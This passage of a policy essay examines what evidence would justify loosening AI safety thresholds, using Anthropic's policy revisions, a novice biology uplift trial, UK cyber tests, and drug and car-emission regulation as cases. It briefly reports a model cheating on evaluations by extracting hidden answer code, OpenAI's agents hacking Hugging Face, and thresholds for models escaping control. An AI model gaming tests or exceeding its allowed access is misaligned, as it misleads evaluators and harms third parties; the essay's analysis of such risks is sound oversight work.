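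This supports putting the burden of persuasion on the developer in most cases. A developer can usually drop an overly strict commitment next quarter, but no one can regain control of stolen weights or a released pathogen. Sunstein himself accepted a version of this argument in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), where he defended paying extra to avoid irreversible harms but pointed out that precautions can cause irreversible losses too. One example is the death of a patient waiting for a treatment. If Anthropic's argument about rivals is right, a careful developer falling behind may be another.

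The reply also depends on somebody doing the study. If no better evidence is coming, waiting has no special value, and the screener again compares *p* with *C*/(*B* + *C*). Both a company that keeps a commitment because the evidence is inadequate and a critic who insists that it do so have a reason to say what evidence would change their minds and who will collect it.

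## What would show that a threshold was too conservative?

To show that a threshold is too conservative, a developer needs evidence that models at or above it are not dangerous enough to need the safeguards it triggers. Most test results that developers publish are about models below the threshold, and those results can only show that the models have not reached it.

### Anthropic's autonomous replication threshold

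Anthropic's first policy required ASL-3 safeguards for any model with certain basic skills that an AI would need to copy itself and keep itself running. In October 2024 the company replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic promised to test such a model further, including for its higher threshold on automated AI research, but the checkpoint did not trigger ASL-3 safeguards.

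The change implied that this much autonomy was not dangerous enough to need those safeguards. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the revised approach as "more flexible and nuanced". But loosening any rule makes it more flexible, so this is not evidence that a particular rule was too strict. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that Anthropic had not explained its reasoning about autonomy, and asked why it needed more flexibility after a year in which it had presumably learned more about the risk.

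Anthropic did publish a review of how well it had followed the old policy. In the October 2024 entry of its public record of revisions, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it considered a stronger test, and that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. These admissions were useful, but they concern how well Anthropic could tell whether a model had reached the threshold, not what a model could do after reaching it.

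Even the first of those questions was hard to answer from outside. Anthropic's warning test for autonomy used five tasks. It triggered a warning if the model solved at least half of them, and one success in ten attempts counted as solving a task. A participant in another discussion, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, pointed out that this suite differed from the set of tasks that defined the threshold.

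Anthropic may well have been right about the checkpoint. A model that can do a day's programming might still be unable to steal its own weights, pay for computers to run on, and avoid being shut down. Without running an experiment, Anthropic could have set out those steps and said which one it expected such a model to fail at, and why. Once it had a model at the checkpoint, it could have tested that prediction in a sealed copy of a real network. Without the prediction or the test, a screener had only the company's judgement to rely on.

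The revision may also have weakened a second layer of protection. In a comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commenter noted that the old policy was meant to prevent both model escape and model theft, while the new one covered only theft. They added that the old policy had not really required protection against escape at ASL-3, so the immediate loss was small.

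### Why finding no danger is weak evidence of safety

Suppose testers try something dangerous *n* times and it never works. The success rate could still be above zero, and there is a simple way to calculate how far above. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

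(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If sixty testers all fail to get past a misuse filter, the statistical rule of three puts the success rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. That result is still consistent with fifty out of a thousand similar attackers succeeding. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 failures in a row. The real number of successes could be higher than the bound implies, because attackers share methods that work and the testers may have been less skilled or patient than they are.

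AI tests often give a model only a few attempts because each one can be expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, and it succeeded in three. A model that succeeds 30% of the time will fail three attempts in a row about a third of the time, so a tester who stopped at three could easily have reported that the model was unable to carry out the attack.

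Comparisons between two groups have a similar problem. A standard significance test assumes there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. Data from a small or careless study rarely do, so if "no significant difference" counts as proof of safety, the worst studies are the most likely to provide it. *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* (Beard, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that only about 20% of non-significant results in addiction research trials were real evidence of no effect, and that the rest came from inconclusive data.

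Non-inferiority testing reverses the starting assumption. Before seeing any data, researchers choose a margin, the largest worsening they would accept. They then assume that the true worsening is at least that large until the data rule it out. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for the worsening and accept the change only if the whole interval lies below the margin.

For example, suppose a developer wants to show that a model gives novices little help with a dangerous task. It runs an uplift trial on a harmless substitute for the task, with 200 people in each group, and decides beforehand that it would accept an increase of up to 2 percentage points. Ten people (5%) succeed without AI and sixteen (8%) succeed with it. The difference is 3 points, and its standard error is

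√(0.05 × 0.95/200 + 0.08 × 0.92/200) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 points. The 95% interval is therefore about 3 ± 4.8, which runs from −1.8 to 7.8 points. It includes zero, so the developer could truthfully report no significant difference. But it also includes an increase of 7 points, which would more than double the number of people who succeed. The trial fails the non-inferiority test by a wide margin.

The developer would need about 2,500 people in each group to have a 90% chance of passing if the model really gave no help. If it would accept an increase of 5 points, about 400 in each group would be enough. The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the interval, because otherwise it could pick 8 points and pass with the data it already had.

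### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence so far on whether AI helps beginners with laboratory biology comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet.

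Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone, without written protocols, on five harmless tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff judging the results did not know who had used AI.

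Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate without AI, the rate with AI could be from under 2% to about 17%.

Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

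The other results tended to favor the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. In an unplanned analysis of all the tasks together, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the models had given a modest benefit.

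In this trial, models that had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks were not much use to beginners in a real laboratory, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A developer could reasonably argue from this that a high benchmark score should not by itself count as reaching a threshold for helping novices. That would be a reason to change the test, but the biology threshold itself could stay where it is, because the trial did not examine how dangerous it would be to help novices make a weapon.

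The main result is weak evidence even for the claim that the models gave little help. By a rough calculation from the nine people who finished, the split between the groups was about 2.5 times as probable if AI made no difference as if it doubled the success rate. The ratio is about 6.5 if the comparison is with a tripling. A screener who started from even odds would need a ratio above 9 even for the reversible change in the earlier example. Counting the cell-growing results would further weaken the case for raising the threshold.

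The participants also differed from some of the people the thresholds concern. They worked alone for a few hours a day, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at. A determined attacker could spend longer and learn to use the models better. Anthropic's higher biology threshold concerns teams that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs, and a trial of undergraduates provides little evidence about them. But Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. They warned against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

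When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it said that its models now passed most of the quick tests. It therefore could not make a strong case that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It had also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because such trials take so long that "more powerful models are available by the time they're completed". It chose to apply the safeguards while unsure. Hong and colleagues had the same timing problem. OpenAI released GPT-5 while their trial was running, and by the time they published in February 2026, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6.

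An old trial is more useful for setting a threshold than for clearing a new model. If a model of a certain ability gives beginners little help, that finding still applies to that level of ability after better models appear. To use it, the developer has to describe the level in a way that applies to other models. The developer also has to allow for better prompting and new tools built around the same model, either of which could make the same level of ability more dangerous.

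### When testers do not get the most out of a model

A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability if the testers used the model badly. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored poorly on a set of puzzle games, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI found that the official testing software did not let the model keep its earlier reasoning or condense it when it grew too long. Turning on both settings tripled the score. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

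OpenAI looked for the fault because the low score was puzzling and made its model look bad. A low score on a test of bioweapons knowledge is good news for the developer, so nobody at the company has the same reason to doubt it. A screener should therefore ask who tried to raise the score, how long they spent, and whether they stood to gain from raising it. It also helps to see how results change as a model processes more text. AISI plotted this for models attempting its simulated attack, showing how far they got. If a model is still improving at the largest amount of text tested, its final score is a lower bound on what it can do.

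Cheating makes low scores harder to interpret too. When the evaluation group METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR said the measured ability depended heavily on how it treated such attempts. Counting them as failures makes the model look weaker, but the ability to extract hidden answers is itself relevant to safety. A developer could get a reassuring score from the same runs by choosing how to count these attempts, so it should report the results with them counted as failures and as successes.

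### When nothing has gone wrong

Developers may also point out that they have applied a safeguard for a long time without incident. One would expect this whether the safeguard was unnecessary or working, so it doesn't show which is true.

Even removing the safeguard and waiting would tell the developer little about a rare disaster, and it would be indefensible. Anthropic has applied ASL-3 safeguards to some of its models since May 2025. Suppose that without them, somebody would use those models in a biological attack once every twenty years on average. There would be about a 93% chance of no attack in the first eighteen months. If the safeguards were not needed, the chance would be 100%. The likelihood ratio is 100/93, or about 1.08, so eighteen months without an attack would be very weak evidence that the safeguards were unnecessary.

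Records kept while the safeguard was running can be more useful than the absence of a disaster. A developer could examine the requests its filter blocked and estimate how many came from people with harmful intentions, and how many of those people an answer could have helped. If nearly all the blocked requests came from students and medical researchers, that would be evidence that the filter was too broad. But it would not show how many attackers the filter had deterred. Another developer's model with similar ability and weaker safeguards may be a better comparison, as long as somebody is looking for misuse of it.

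### Results that expire

A reassuring test result can quickly go out of date. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest test of hacking ability so far, which simulates a company network with strong security and no planted weaknesses. AISI reported on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in every run it completed.

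Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, the head of the institute, wrote that it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

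The conditions favoured the models. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave them more initial access than intended. These are reasons not to assume that the models could break into any well-run company, but they do little to justify a developer's reliance on the earlier failures.

Suppose that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had used GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to argue that its cybersecurity threshold was too cautious. The results would have been accurate, and a screener might have been impressed that a leading model could not get into the network. But the next major model got in every time. A screener who expected abilities to improve gradually would have had no warning, because the test recorded only whether a model got all the way in. A model that nearly succeeded would have looked the same as one that was nowhere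 close. Partial scores, like the step-by-step results in the biology trial, would have been more informative.

A developer can estimate how long a result will last, but such estimates have been wrong. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, based on how long the tasks take human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too. If a developer's result stopped being reassuring once models could complete tasks four times longer, it would last 16 months under the first estimate and a little over nine under the second. This kind of evidence should have an early expiry date, and the release of a much stronger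 model should bring that date forward.

Evidence of danger does not go out of date the way evidence of safety does. If a model can break into a hardened network, a later and more capable one probably can too, at least with its safeguards off. So a developer can reasonably tighten a rule based on an old test, but would usually need a recent one to loosen it.

### How varenicline lost its boxed warning

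In one case, a drug regulator relaxed a safety measure only after collecting good evidence. Varenicline, sold by Pfizer as Chantix, helps people stop smoking. In 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required it to carry a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, about suicidal thoughts, aggression and other psychiatric effects. *How do smoking cessation medicines compare with respect to their neuropsychiatric safety?* explains that the warnings were based on spontaneous reports. Such reports can reveal a problem, but they cannot show how common it is, and giving up smoking can itself make people anxious or depressed.

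The FDA asked the manufacturers for a large randomised trial. While it was under way, Pfizer asked the agency to remove the warning on the basis of other studies, and in 2014 most of the FDA's outside advisers voted to keep the warning until the trial had finished. In the meantime, the warning presumably put off some smokers who might have quit with the drug's help, but the trial would provide better evidence than the studies Pfizer cited.

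The trial, called EAGLES, ran from 2011 to 2015 in 16 countries. The researchers randomly assigned 8,144 smokers to varenicline, another drug called bupropion, a nicotine patch or a placebo, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was getting which. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, with another 12 weeks of follow-up. About half of the participants had a psychiatric disorder, so the trial included many of the people the warning was mainly meant to protect. At each visit, trained interviewers asked directly about psychiatric symptoms. The main measure combined 16 kinds of symptom, from severe anxiety to suicide.

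The table compares varenicline with the placebo, using the differences and standard errors that Beard and colleagues reported. The last column gives the increase that the trial's planners wanted to be able to detect, 75% above the expected rate.

| Participants | Extra people with symptoms, in percentage points | 95% interval | Increase the planners wanted to detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 0.3 | −0.9 to 1.5 | 3.9 |
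| Without a psychiatric disorder | −1.1 | −2.3 to 0.1 | 2.6 |
| With a psychiatric disorder | 1.6 | −0.4 to 3.6 | 5.3 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. More importantly, every interval lies below the figure in the last column, so varenicline would have passed in all three rows if those figures had been non-inferiority margins. These results would still not satisfy someone who would accept an increase of only 2 points in people with psychiatric disorders.

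Beard and colleagues also calculated how much more probable the data were if varenicline had no effect than if it caused an increase of roughly the size the planners had in mind. The data were about 14 times more probable for all participants together, but only about twice as probable for those with psychiatric disorders. In December 2016 the FDA removed the boxed warning but kept a less prominent one on the label. It said the risk was lower than it had suspected but still present, especially for people with a history of mental illness.

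Some criticisms remain. Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which made the drugs, paid for EAGLES. The researchers accepted psychiatric patients only if they were stable and not considered at high risk of suicide, so the trial provides weaker evidence about the most vulnerable people. The findings also depended on which problems were counted. The Cochrane review *Antidepressants for smoking cessation* concluded that bupropion does increase psychiatric problems. More than 95% of its data came from EAGLES, but it counted problems of any severity, while the trial's main measure left out mild ones.

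EAGLES also could not rule out a very rare effect. None of the 2,016 people who took varenicline died by suicide during the trial. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the suicide rate is therefore about 1 in 670, which would be terrible for a drug with millions of users. The FDA had to judge the risk of suicide from the results for milder, more common symptoms.

AI developers have to make a similar inference from common events to rare ones, but the link is much weaker. Suicidal thoughts often come before suicide, and doctors have studied the connection for decades. Nobody has comparable data linking success in a biology laboratory to mass murder. The trial's participants could also consent to the risk, unlike most of the people an AI-assisted attack would kill. And a single successful attacker could cause most of the harm that a threshold is meant to prevent, whereas one patient's bad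 reaction does not spread to the others.

The drug also stayed the same from 2009 to 2016, so the FDA had seven years to find out whether its warning was too strong. An AI developer that took seven years to check a threshold would be studying a model that nobody used any more. The developer can still copy how the drug study was done. An outside body asked for the study, the researchers decided what to measure before they had the results, and half of the participants came from the group most likely to be harmed.

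## What would show that a requirement is impractical?

A developer can accept that a threshold marks a real danger and still argue that it cannot do what its framework requires once a model reaches that threshold. This argument is about what the developer can build and afford, so the relevant evidence is engineering reports, accounts and schedules. Capability tests cannot settle it. Which evidence a screener needs most depends on what the developer means by "impractical".

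### Four meanings of "impractical"

The developer may mean that nobody can meet the requirement, a claim that a single success at another company would refute. To support the claim, the developer should document what its engineers tried, how many people worked on it and for how long, and where each attempt failed. This would only show that one team could not do it, so the screener also needs an opinion from independent engineers. They should name the missing piece, such as a kind of secure chip that no one makes yet, because otherwise nobody will know when the requirement has become possible.

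If a company cannot meet a requirement alone, it should be able to name what only others can supply, such as secret intelligence about likely attackers, and show that it asked for it. Developers often use similar words to mean that a company acting alone would fall behind its rivals. That company could still meet the requirement, so this is an argument about competition and needs separate evidence.

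A requirement can also be possible but too costly. A firm that claims this needs to give figures, such as OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds 20% overhead. The screener can compare the cost with what similar firms spend and with the harm the safeguard prevents.

The developer may also have been able to meet the requirement if it had started earlier. Dated plans, staffing records and missed milestones would show whether it was slow or unlucky. AI developers have less excuse than most companies for running out of time, because they partly set their own deadlines. A safeguard is required when a model reaches a threshold, and the developer decides when to train that model. If the safeguard is late, the developer can wait, and if it refuses, its real objection is to what it would lose by waiting.

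### A testing round that finished three days late

Anthropic's first policy required capability tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late, and it lengthened the interval to six months. It said the extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation, and that a longer interval would avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

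Rushed testing is a real problem, but the delay was three days, about 3% of the old testing interval, and Anthropic doubled that interval. A two-week grace period would have covered the delay. More time might also have fixed the gaps in elicitation that Anthropic admitted to, but a checklist might have fixed them too, and Anthropic did start tracking such gaps systematically.

Anthropic could test whether three months is too short by recording the scores at the end of a three-month round, letting the testers work on the same model for another six weeks, and recording the scores again. A large rise would show that it is. If the scores hardly moved, the old interval was long enough and the late round was a scheduling problem. Anthropic's explanation gives no scores from before and after the three extra days.

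A longer interval also lets results go further out of date. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six. Extending the interval from three months to six would then make sense only if a rushed round found less than about 64% of the ability an unhurried one would. With AISI's earlier estimate of eight months, the figure is 77%. These rates are for hacking and date from after Anthropic's decision, so they only illustrate the comparison, but Anthropic could have made it with its own data.

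### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, was a much bigger change. It removed language from earlier versions that implied Anthropic would stop developing or releasing models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. It also moved protection against theft by foreign states, roughly SL4 on the RAND scale, from Anthropic's own requirements to its recommendations for the whole industry.

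Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave up a promise about stronger future safeguards but did not weaken any it already had. That promise had always been conditional. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second let it do so if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act.

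One of Anthropic's reasons for the change was that its thresholds were ambiguous. It had hoped that crossing one would persuade governments and other companies to act, but often nobody could tell whether a model had crossed, so the case for action was weak. This is a good reason not to rely on thresholds to persuade others, but it does not show that the safeguards are impractical. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards while still unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold.

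Anthropic also quoted a report on the security of model weights by RAND, a research institute, which judged that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. SL5 is supposed to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. This is the best evidence of impossibility in the announcement, because it comes from outside the company and identifies whose help is needed. But version 3.0 also turned SL4 into a recommendation, and a judgement about SL5 does not show that SL4 is unachievable. RAND's judgement is also only about what is possible now, so somebody should check it again as security improves.

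Anthropic claimed more broadly that the safeguards for its higher levels "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action", but it had left most of those safeguards undefined. Engineers cannot attempt an unwritten requirement or estimate its cost, so Anthropic was predicting that the requirements would be impractical. It could have drafted a standard for the next level, asked outside engineers to estimate the cost and time, and published a list of the parts that needed a government's help. To its credit, it decided against defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply.

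ASL-3, the one level that Anthropic had defined and reached, turned out to be practical. The company reports that it put the safeguards in place by itself and "at reasonable costs", and that it developed better misuse filters to comply. This shows that a requirement can push a company to build safeguards it might not have built otherwise. But the success is not a reliable guide to the higher levels, because Anthropic had made the task easier by excluding sophisticated insiders from the security standard the same month, and because stopping a foreign intelligence service is much harder than stopping the attackers ASL-3 was designed for.

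Williams and Freund describe another justification, based on incentives. Crossing one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said he felt this pressure but did not think it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

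This incentive is a serious problem, but every rule with consequences creates an incentive like it. Income tax gives people a reason to under-report their income, and governments respond by auditing them. Anthropic could similarly have asked an outside body to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's view that no well-established organisations existed for broad outside review, and reply that committing to work with such organisations would help create them. Anthropic's objection is weaker now, because in September 2026 its chief executive committed the company, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

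### The dispute over version 3.0

Karnofsky defended the rewrite mainly by arguing that developers know too little about the future to write rules that will still make sense when they apply, and that a bad rule diverts people from more useful safety work. He thought ambitious but achievable goals motivate a company best. Securing the weights against state-backed thieves in time could have meant pausing for years, which he thought would be a mistake while other developers carried on. The new policy relies instead on the Frontier Safety Roadmap, on which Anthropic grades itself, and on Risk Reports.

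Some critics partly agreed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" given what Anthropic was trying to do, and thought Anthropic should never have published it. The qualification about Anthropic's aims matters because the company could have paused, but not for years while staying among the leading developers. Keeping the commitment was therefore possible, but Anthropic would have fallen behind by an amount that depended on what rivals did.

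Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it. They considered three options for Anthropic. It could keep the commitment, actually pause, and fall behind. It could keep the commitment and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could openly drop the commitment and add other measures, the option they preferred. They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would copy the loosening without copying the new reports.

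They named some promises that Anthropic could have made alone and without giving up much, including minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. A screener should look for promises like these in any revision of this kind. If a requirement is impractical, that is a reason to replace it with the strongest practical one, and Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement why it didn't make these promises.

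*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was harsher. It credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the promise, but argues that the company still broke a promise that people had relied on. Habryka recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Drake Thomas, an employee who supported the rewrite, accepted that he and others had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement. Under the *Fox* decision, a government agency that changed a policy people had relied on would have to give a more detailed justification than usual.

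Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn, and said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz answered that if a lack of regulation forces a company to weaken its plans, the company should have spent the previous years loudly demanding regulation. Williams and Freund made a milder version of the same criticism. The criticism suggests testing any company's claim that it cannot act alone by looking at how hard it has tried to get others to act with it.

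Mowshowitz also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a significant sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. Eight months later, Anthropic announced a delay that may show whether he was wrong.

### What one company did alone in November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident prompted the decision.

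Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on improving later ones.

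The delay is evidence against the broadest version of Anthropic's argument. In June 2026, the company raised the idea of a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. It said a pause would hold only if all the leading developers took part, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In September, Amodei listed limits on the pace of progress among the steps that needed industry-wide coordination. By November, Anthropic had adopted a modest limit on its own.

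Anthropic's voluntary delay was also close to what the old commitment required, which was to hold back training until the safeguards were good enough. Constantin noted that the delay came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The old policy had a similar threshold, which people at the company generally understood to require protection against state-backed thieves. If Anthropic had kept that policy, it might have been required to pause that autumn.

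But a voluntary delay of six weeks does not show that the company could have managed a mandatory one lasting years. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By that reasoning, Anthropic would lose its place at the frontier if it paused for a year. It could also afford the six-week delay better than most companies, because it had begun trading on November 19 after raising $81 billion in what Ortutay described as the largest initial public offering on record.

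Other episodes help to show what companies can manage. Kahn (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks and added security controls after its own agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei said Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons. Anthropic will soon have records of how many customers and staff, and how much of its lead, it lost because of its latest delay. If it publishes them, a screener could check the next claim about what a company loses by pausing against real figures.

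*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, makes explicit that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, which also leaves it free not to pause. Commenting on earlier slowdowns, the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

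### The car makers and the 1975 emission limits

Half a century earlier, American car makers claimed impracticality under much stricter rules. In 1967 the health secretary complained to Congress that pollution controls tended "to meander along" until regulation sped them up. Two years later, the Justice Department accused the four largest manufacturers of conspiring to delay them. In December 1970 Congress responded by requiring new cars to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) from the 1975 model year. It knew that manufacturers did not yet have the technology and wanted to force them to develop it.

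It also gave them a way out. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the limits for one year if four conditions held:

1. The suspension was essential to the public interest, or to public health and welfare.
2. The companies had made all good-faith efforts to comply.
3. The applicant had established that effective technology was not available, or had not been available for long enough.
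4. A study by the National Academy of Sciences, and other information, had not indicated that the technology was available.

Congress therefore put the burden of proof on the companies and required evidence from a body that did not make cars. Five manufacturers applied in spring 1972. The EPA had results from 500 test vehicles, and only one had met the limits. None had run for 50,000 miles, the distance over which cars had to comply. The companies' records often left out a description of the car or the purpose of the test, and the companies had seldom repeated a test or explained why it failed.

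The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, thought these results did not prove that the companies would fail in 1975. He adjusted them for several factors, including the lead content of future fuel, wear over time and the chance to replace a part once. He predicted from the adjusted figures that the companies could probably comply, and he refused the suspension.

The companies appealed, and in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Harold Leventhal sent the case back to the EPA. He rejected the companies' argument that technology had to exist in 1972 to count as available. The EPA could predict improvements, but not by looking into a "crystal ball". The companies had produced test results, and the National Academy had found that the technology was not available at the time. The EPA therefore had to show that its method of prediction was reliable, and the court found that it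 had not. For General Motors, the EPA had taken results from cars without a catalytic converter and estimated how they would perform with one, based on tests mostly of Ford's cars.

The court also compared the harm from each possible mistake. Suspending the limits needlessly would do modest environmental damage, because 1974 cars already emitted 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than cars without controls. Wrongly refusing a suspension could disrupt an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs. In the earlier formula, *C* was small and *B* was large, so the companies did not need overwhelming proof. An EPA official had argued that the agency could correct a wrong refusal by relaxing the limits later. Leventhal replied that this would hurt the most advanced company. Ford seemed to be ahead, and if the limits were relaxed because General Motors couldn't meet them,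 Ford would have spent money on cleaner cars that drove worse than its competitor's.

AI developers could face the same problem. If a framework allows a company to loosen its safeguards whenever a rival can't or won't match them, the companies that invest most in safeguards have the most to lose.

In April 1973 the EPA granted the one-year suspension but set interim limits. The table lists these in grams per mile, next to the limits Congress had wanted and an interim standard Ford had proposed.

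| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |
| Ford's proposal | 1.6 | 19 |
| EPA interim limits, most states | 1.5 | 15 |
| EPA interim limits, California | 0.9 | 9 |

Manufacturers fitted catalytic converters to most of their 1975 models and met the interim limits. Congress and the EPA postponed the full limits several more times, and they took effect in 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide. The companies were right that they could not meet the full limits in 1975, but the limits were not impossible. The EPA also got cleaner cars than Ford had offered, because it kept asking for more even though the companies could not yet meet the full limits.

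The case for leniency is weaker for AI, because a year of dirtier cars added only a little to a problem that later cars would reduce, while the theft of a model's weights can't be undone. Impracticality is also harder to prove for AI safeguards, because a car passes or fails an emissions test, and no comparable test shows whether a company could stop a foreign intelligence service. The four conditions would still make a good checklist. Judged by them, Anthropic's February 2026 revision had an outside opinion in its favour, from RAND, but only about the highest level of security. It included no record of failed attempts to meet the next level.

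### What an impractical requirement can justify

The car makers' difficulties did not make exhaust fumes less harmful. Similarly, a developer that proves its requirement impractical has not shown that the danger was overstated, so its framework should keep describing that danger as before.

The developer may have a good case for more time. Any extension should have an end date and an interim requirement, as the EPA's did, and the developer should have to reapply if it needs longer. Version 3.0 set no date by which Anthropic would adopt SL4.

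The developer may also be able to provide the same protection another way. If it cannot yet secure a model against foreign states, it might keep the model on a few isolated machines or train a less capable one. It would have to show that the substitute works against the same attackers. Anthropic's Roadmap includes ambitious security research, but research that may produce a safeguard later does not count as a substitute.

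If neither is possible and the developer goes ahead anyway, it should admit the gap. Anthropic has promised that its Risk Reports will address the gaps between its own measures and its recommendations for the industry. Such disclosure lets legislators and customers respond, though Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would cause as much alarm as a pause. The admission should be specific enough to act on, naming the missing safeguard, the attackers it would have stopped, and what the developer would need to build it.

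## What would show that the science has moved on?

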